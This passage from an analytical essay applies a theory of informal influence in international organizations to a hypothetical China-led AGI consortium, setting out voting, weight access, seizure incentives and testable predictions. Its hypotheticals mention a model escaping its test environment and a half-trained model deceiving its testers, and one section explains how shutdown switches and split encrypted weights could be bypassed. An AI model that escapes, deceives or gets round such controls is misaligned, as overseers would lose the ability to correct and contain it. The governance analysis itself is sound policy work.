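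The bias can also make China look worse. A US congressional committee has looked for Chinese influence across the UN, and journalists know that such stories attract readers. Fewer people investigate what Japan or France asks of the same agencies. A list of known incidents could therefore make China seem more unusual than it is, even if the list also understates how often China succeeds.

Some of the difference between American and Chinese conduct in the published record may also reflect what researchers were able to see. Stone had access to confidential IMF files, whereas at the AIIB even the outside adviser to the 2023 review did not see the evidence that the review collected.

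Loan statistics avoid part of this problem, because the AIIB publishes its approved projects whether or not anyone complains. But the statistics can't show which proposals staff discouraged before the bank published anything. They could also miss favours that went to different countries each year, since the average might show no pattern.

Missing evidence is still not a sign of hidden control. If critics treat loans to China's friends as favouritism and loans to its rivals as attempts to hide it, no loan could count against the accusation. Testing the accusation requires saying in advance what interference would look like and then checking complete records. For the AIIB, the most useful record would be a list of every proposal its screening committee turned down, with the reasons. For 5G, 3GPP's records of contested votes would serve the same purpose.

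## What China might do if it led an AGI consortium

No AGI consortium exists, so any account of how China would run one is an inference from Stone's theory and China's record in other organizations. The two conflict in places, and neither covers a technology that might give its owner a lasting lead over everyone else.

### The proposals

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility as the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and share the benefits. Many states could join the ban, but only a much smaller group of vetted researchers would do the sensitive work. The paper sets no voting rule, but it suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

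*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a historical model for such a consortium. Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned the first global satellite communications network. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and new members could not push its share below 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States could block anything but needed some European support to pass these decisions. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, including budgets and contracts. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could then pass those decisions without Europe.

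A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), proposes a design based on this history. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Eight other democracies would be founding members, and China could join but not as a founder.

Other proposals divide power differently. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a hypothetical joint US-Chinese laboratory called OpenSeek, which would build one base model and adapt it separately for each country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would stop such work and give the United States and China a veto each. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* would leave development to companies and encourage people around the world to buy shares in them. OpenAI has backed a US-led oversight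 body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

Chinese proposals for building AGI jointly seem scarce. A China Daily commentary by a fellow at the Center for China and Globalization comes closest. It compares WAICO, the organization that Li Qiang proposed in 2025, to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Unlike CERN, however, WAICO as founded does not run a laboratory.

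*AI proposals at Two Sessions* reports that Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, suggested China treat AGI like "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that gave it nuclear weapons and its first satellite. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, includes AGI among the themes of a collection on Chinese and American AI, but as a subject for dialogue between the two governments.

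### A hypothetical project in Shanghai

Suppose, as an illustration, that China hosts an AGI project in Shanghai with 38 members, each with one vote. The project copies WAICO's two-thirds rule, so 26 votes pass a decision if everyone votes. China supplies 60 percent of the computing power from a data centre in Shanghai, and the other 37 members supply the rest from data centres in their own countries.

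Even this may be too generous to the other members. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates countries' computing power in October 2025, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries 79,000 between them. If China contributed all of its computing power, the other members would need about 154,000 to supply 40 percent of the total, nearly twice what those six countries had. If the other members could contribute only 50,000, China would contribute 75,000 to keep the same split, leaving about two-thirds of its computing power for its own laboratories.

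### Admitting a member

Stone would expect China to let the members decide most membership applications, because one more small state changes little. Taiwan is the exception, and China could probably keep it out without breaking any rules. WAICO's treaty is open to states, and most governments don't recognize Taiwan as one. The treaty also sets no criteria for admission, as Magliveras notes, so its Council could reject an applicant without showing that it was unqualified.

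China's record suggests that it would actively recruit members. When each member has an equal vote, a large coalition is an advantage, as the FAO election showed, so China would have good reason to offer poorer countries low dues and training. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) highlights 5,000 training places for developing countries among the results of that year's AI conference in Shanghai. Admitting members could be a way for China to win later votes, although in Stone's theory admission is mostly routine business.

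A larger membership would make secrets harder to keep, so China could give new members a vote but keep their nationals out of the laboratory. It might do this to hoard knowledge, but it could also have security reasons. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend something similar on security grounds, whoever leads the project.

### Setting safety rules

A safety rule might bar the project from training a larger model until the current one has passed certain tests. If Stone is right, China would influence the drafting of such a rule through the consortium's staff, and would override the members only if a rule was likely to delay the project by many months.

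A Chinese government that took warnings about AI seriously might want the consortium to require strict tests. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from China, including one that AI could eventually cause human extinction. But MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, was looking for encouraging signs, and experts who give such warnings don't set government policy.

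In the Doing Business affair, World Bank staff raised China's rank by adjusting a few debatable results. A consortium's staff could adjust safety test results in the same way, because those also leave room for judgment. Suppose a model fails if it escapes from its test environment in more than 20 of 100 attempts, and the testers record 22 escapes. If a manager reclassifies three doubtful cases, the model passes, and the members who voted for the rule may never find out.

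China's record gives consortium members more reason to watch for small corrections to test results than for attempts to set aside major rules, which is the risk the theory emphasizes. Chinese officials spent months complaining about a business ranking, so they would be unlikely to stay silent about a test that could delay AGI.

### Granting access to the model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. On Stone's account, China could accept equal votes on who gets a copy because it would have other means of control. The finished weights would be in Shanghai, and a secretariat friendly to China could repeatedly cite security reasons to delay sending them.

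China's veto at the AIIB suggests that it would want more than this. China has no veto in WAICO, but it has much less to lose there. Members of an AGI consortium could vote to give away the consortium's most valuable product, so China would probably demand a written right to refuse. That makes equal votes the least realistic part of the hypothetical.

Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models' weights is a weak reason to expect more openness. They did so while they were behind their American rivals and a free model was a good way to attract users. A government that held one of the world's best models would have much more to lose by publishing it. It might let members use the model only through computers in Shanghai, where it could slow or cut off their access. Abecassis and colleagues warn of the same danger for any country that depends on American or Chinese systems.

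### Halting a training run

Suppose testers report that a half-trained model has begun to deceive them. Twenty-six members vote to stop training, but China wants to continue because it thinks an American company is about to finish a similar model. China has a vital interest at stake, so Stone would expect it to override the vote.

China could continue a training run without the other members' help. If the whole project needs 90 days for a run, China could do the same work in 150 days with its 60 percent of the computing power. The others could therefore slow China down by withdrawing, but they could not stop it. If China wanted a halt, it could switch off its own machines, and the others would need 225 days to finish with their 40 percent. These figures assume that the work divides perfectly between sites, which it would not.

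None of the organizations China has dealt with could order it to stop important work at home, so its record offers no close precedent. The nearest case is probably New IP, a proposed internet standard. When the ITU's study groups turned it down, its Chinese backers did not defy the decision, but parts of the plan came back under other names. Similarly, China might end the official run and let a national laboratory continue with many of the same engineers, which the other members would find harder to prove than an open override. But AGI would be worth far more than an internet standard, so China might simply ignore a vote to stop.

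### When one override is enough

In Stone's theory, leading states hold back because they expect to need the other members again. In the earlier numerical example, the leading state got 30 points a year inside the organization and 20 alone. If it broke up the organization, the state would lose 10 points a year, or 200 over 20 years, whereas an override on a vital matter gained it only 13.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leading state can take a finished AGI system and shut the others out. This is worth 500 points if it brings a lasting advantage and nothing if it doesn't. If the state would lose 20 years of cooperation, worth 200 points, it comes out ahead on average by seizing the system when the chance of a lasting advantage is above 40 percent. If the project would have lasted only five more years, the state gives up 50 points, and a chance above 10 percent is enough.

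The other members could do little to punish a state that no longer needed them. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one had gained a decisive advantage.

Nobody knows whether the first AGI would give its holder a lasting advantage. If several developers reached AGI within months of one another, China might gain little by seizing the project. But governments would have to decide whether to join before they knew. Those with the most chips and engineers would want strong safeguards first, so a project that relied on trust would mostly attract states with little to contribute.

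Leaving might also be an empty threat. MAGIC would outlaw advanced AI work outside its own facility, and Forethought's 2026 design has members stop training frontier models elsewhere. Both rules are meant to prevent a race, but they also take away the members' alternatives, which in Stone's theory restrain the leading state.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies could build frontier models together without the United States or China. They project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion, which a group of rich countries could afford. They also say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than those two, but that count includes people who left home for an American laboratory and may not want to return.

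Many likely members of a Shanghai project couldn't afford to join such a group anyway. They could buy access to American models or download open ones, but they would have no say in how those models were built.

### China's own laboratories

China's alternative to a consortium is to develop AGI in its own laboratories, which are still behind the American ones. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It estimated that the gap could grow to nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American companies are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' output.

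Most other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*.

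Comparisons of test scores vary much more. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. On the index that Tom's Hardware used a few weeks later, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a gap of 28 percent. A gap measured in months is easier to interpret, but its trend is disputed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI shows a widening gap, while an independent index shows a fairly steady one.

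China is six to eight months behind the United States and can carry on alone, so Stone would expect the other members to tolerate some overrides by China. But taking the consortium's model would not put China ahead of the United States unless the consortium had already overtaken the American companies. For now, that makes a seizure less tempting than the invented numbers imply, although seizing the model would still put China far ahead of the other 37 members. If chip controls tighten further, China will need its partners more and will probably treat them better, though it will have less reason to if its laboratories catch up.

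### Who controls the building

A treaty could bar the Chinese police from the Shanghai data centre, as treaties often do for the headquarters of international organizations, but it couldn't physically keep the government out. The government could also put pressure on Chinese engineers through their careers and families in China, whatever the treaty said about their independence.

Forethought's 2026 design tries to address this problem with technical controls. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the full set. In the Shanghai project, 26 of the 38 members would have to agree.

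These measures would make a seizure harder but not impossible. The chips must read the weights while the model runs, which gives whoever operates the chips a chance to copy the weights. A host could also cut the connection that carries the shutdown signal. The members could instead set the machines to stop unless every member kept renewing its permission, but then a minority might be able to stall the project by not renewing theirs.

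Moving the data centre to Singapore would probably do more to limit China than any voting rule. China would have good reason to refuse.

### The same questions for an American project

Forethought designed its switches and split weights to guard against the United States, not China. Many of the predictions for the Shanghai project would also apply to an American-led one.

Washington would also want to keep its main rival from sharing control. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. It also leaves out Taiwan, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan might therefore not be a founder of either a US-led or a China-led project, even though Forethought considers the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC irreplaceable for now.

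With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide most matters alone. Releasing weights would need a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block a release. A written veto over the weights would therefore not be unique to China. American officials already treat access to the best models as a security matter. In June 2026, the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release two of its models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

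An American government, like a Chinese one, might resist a halt on the grounds that the other country wouldn't stop. That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we can't pause because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. A Chinese official who had just lost the vote in Shanghai could say the same about the Americans.

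Intelsat gives some reason to expect American restraint. The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but it accepted rules that required its allies' support, and the members made most decisions unanimously. The United States also had informal influence, because an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In 1973, new agreements capped the US share of the votes at 40 percent. But by then the United States had got its way on the early choices it cared about most, such as the type of satellite, and with AGI the early choices might be the only ones that matter.

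The United States would also have more reason than China to seize a finished system as long as American laboratories are ahead, because the danger of seizure comes from being in the lead.

China would probably still differ from the United States in seeking many members with equal votes. At Intelsat, the United States wanted weighted votes to preserve its dominance, and it left developing countries out of the first negotiations partly because it expected them to favour equal votes. The Communist Party might also have authority over Chinese staff, which has no close American equivalent.

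Forethought also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to lead to dictatorship, partly because few democratic leaders want that. This seems reasonable, but it is more about what a state would do with AGI than about whether it would override its partners to get it.

### What would confirm or refute the predictions

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
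| China keeps Taiwan out but otherwise recruits widely | Low dues, and training offers aimed at poorer countries before important votes | China accepts Taiwan under any name, or tries to keep the membership small |
| Chinese pressure affects test results more than the text of safety rules | Scores change between draft and final reports after Chinese officials complain | Testers publish a result that delays the project, and it stands despite complaints |
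| China demands a written right to refuse the release of weights | The treaty requires the consent of the host or the largest contributor | China loses a vote on release and hands over the weights |
| If it loses a vote to halt, China stops the official run but continues elsewhere | A national laboratory hires the project's engineers and starts a similar run | Inspectors confirm that Chinese laboratories have stopped similar work too |
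| China shares less as its lead grows | Members lose access as the project overtakes American companies | Members get wider access after it has done so |

The founding treaty would show whether China had demanded a veto over the model weights, long before the project trained anything. To check the safety test results, members would need every draft of the safety reports, including those the staff would rather not keep.

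Part of the last prediction can be tested without a consortium. If Chinese companies catch up with American ones and still publish the weights of their best models, the prediction is probably too pessimistic. If they stop, the reason could be commercial, unless the government told them to stop.
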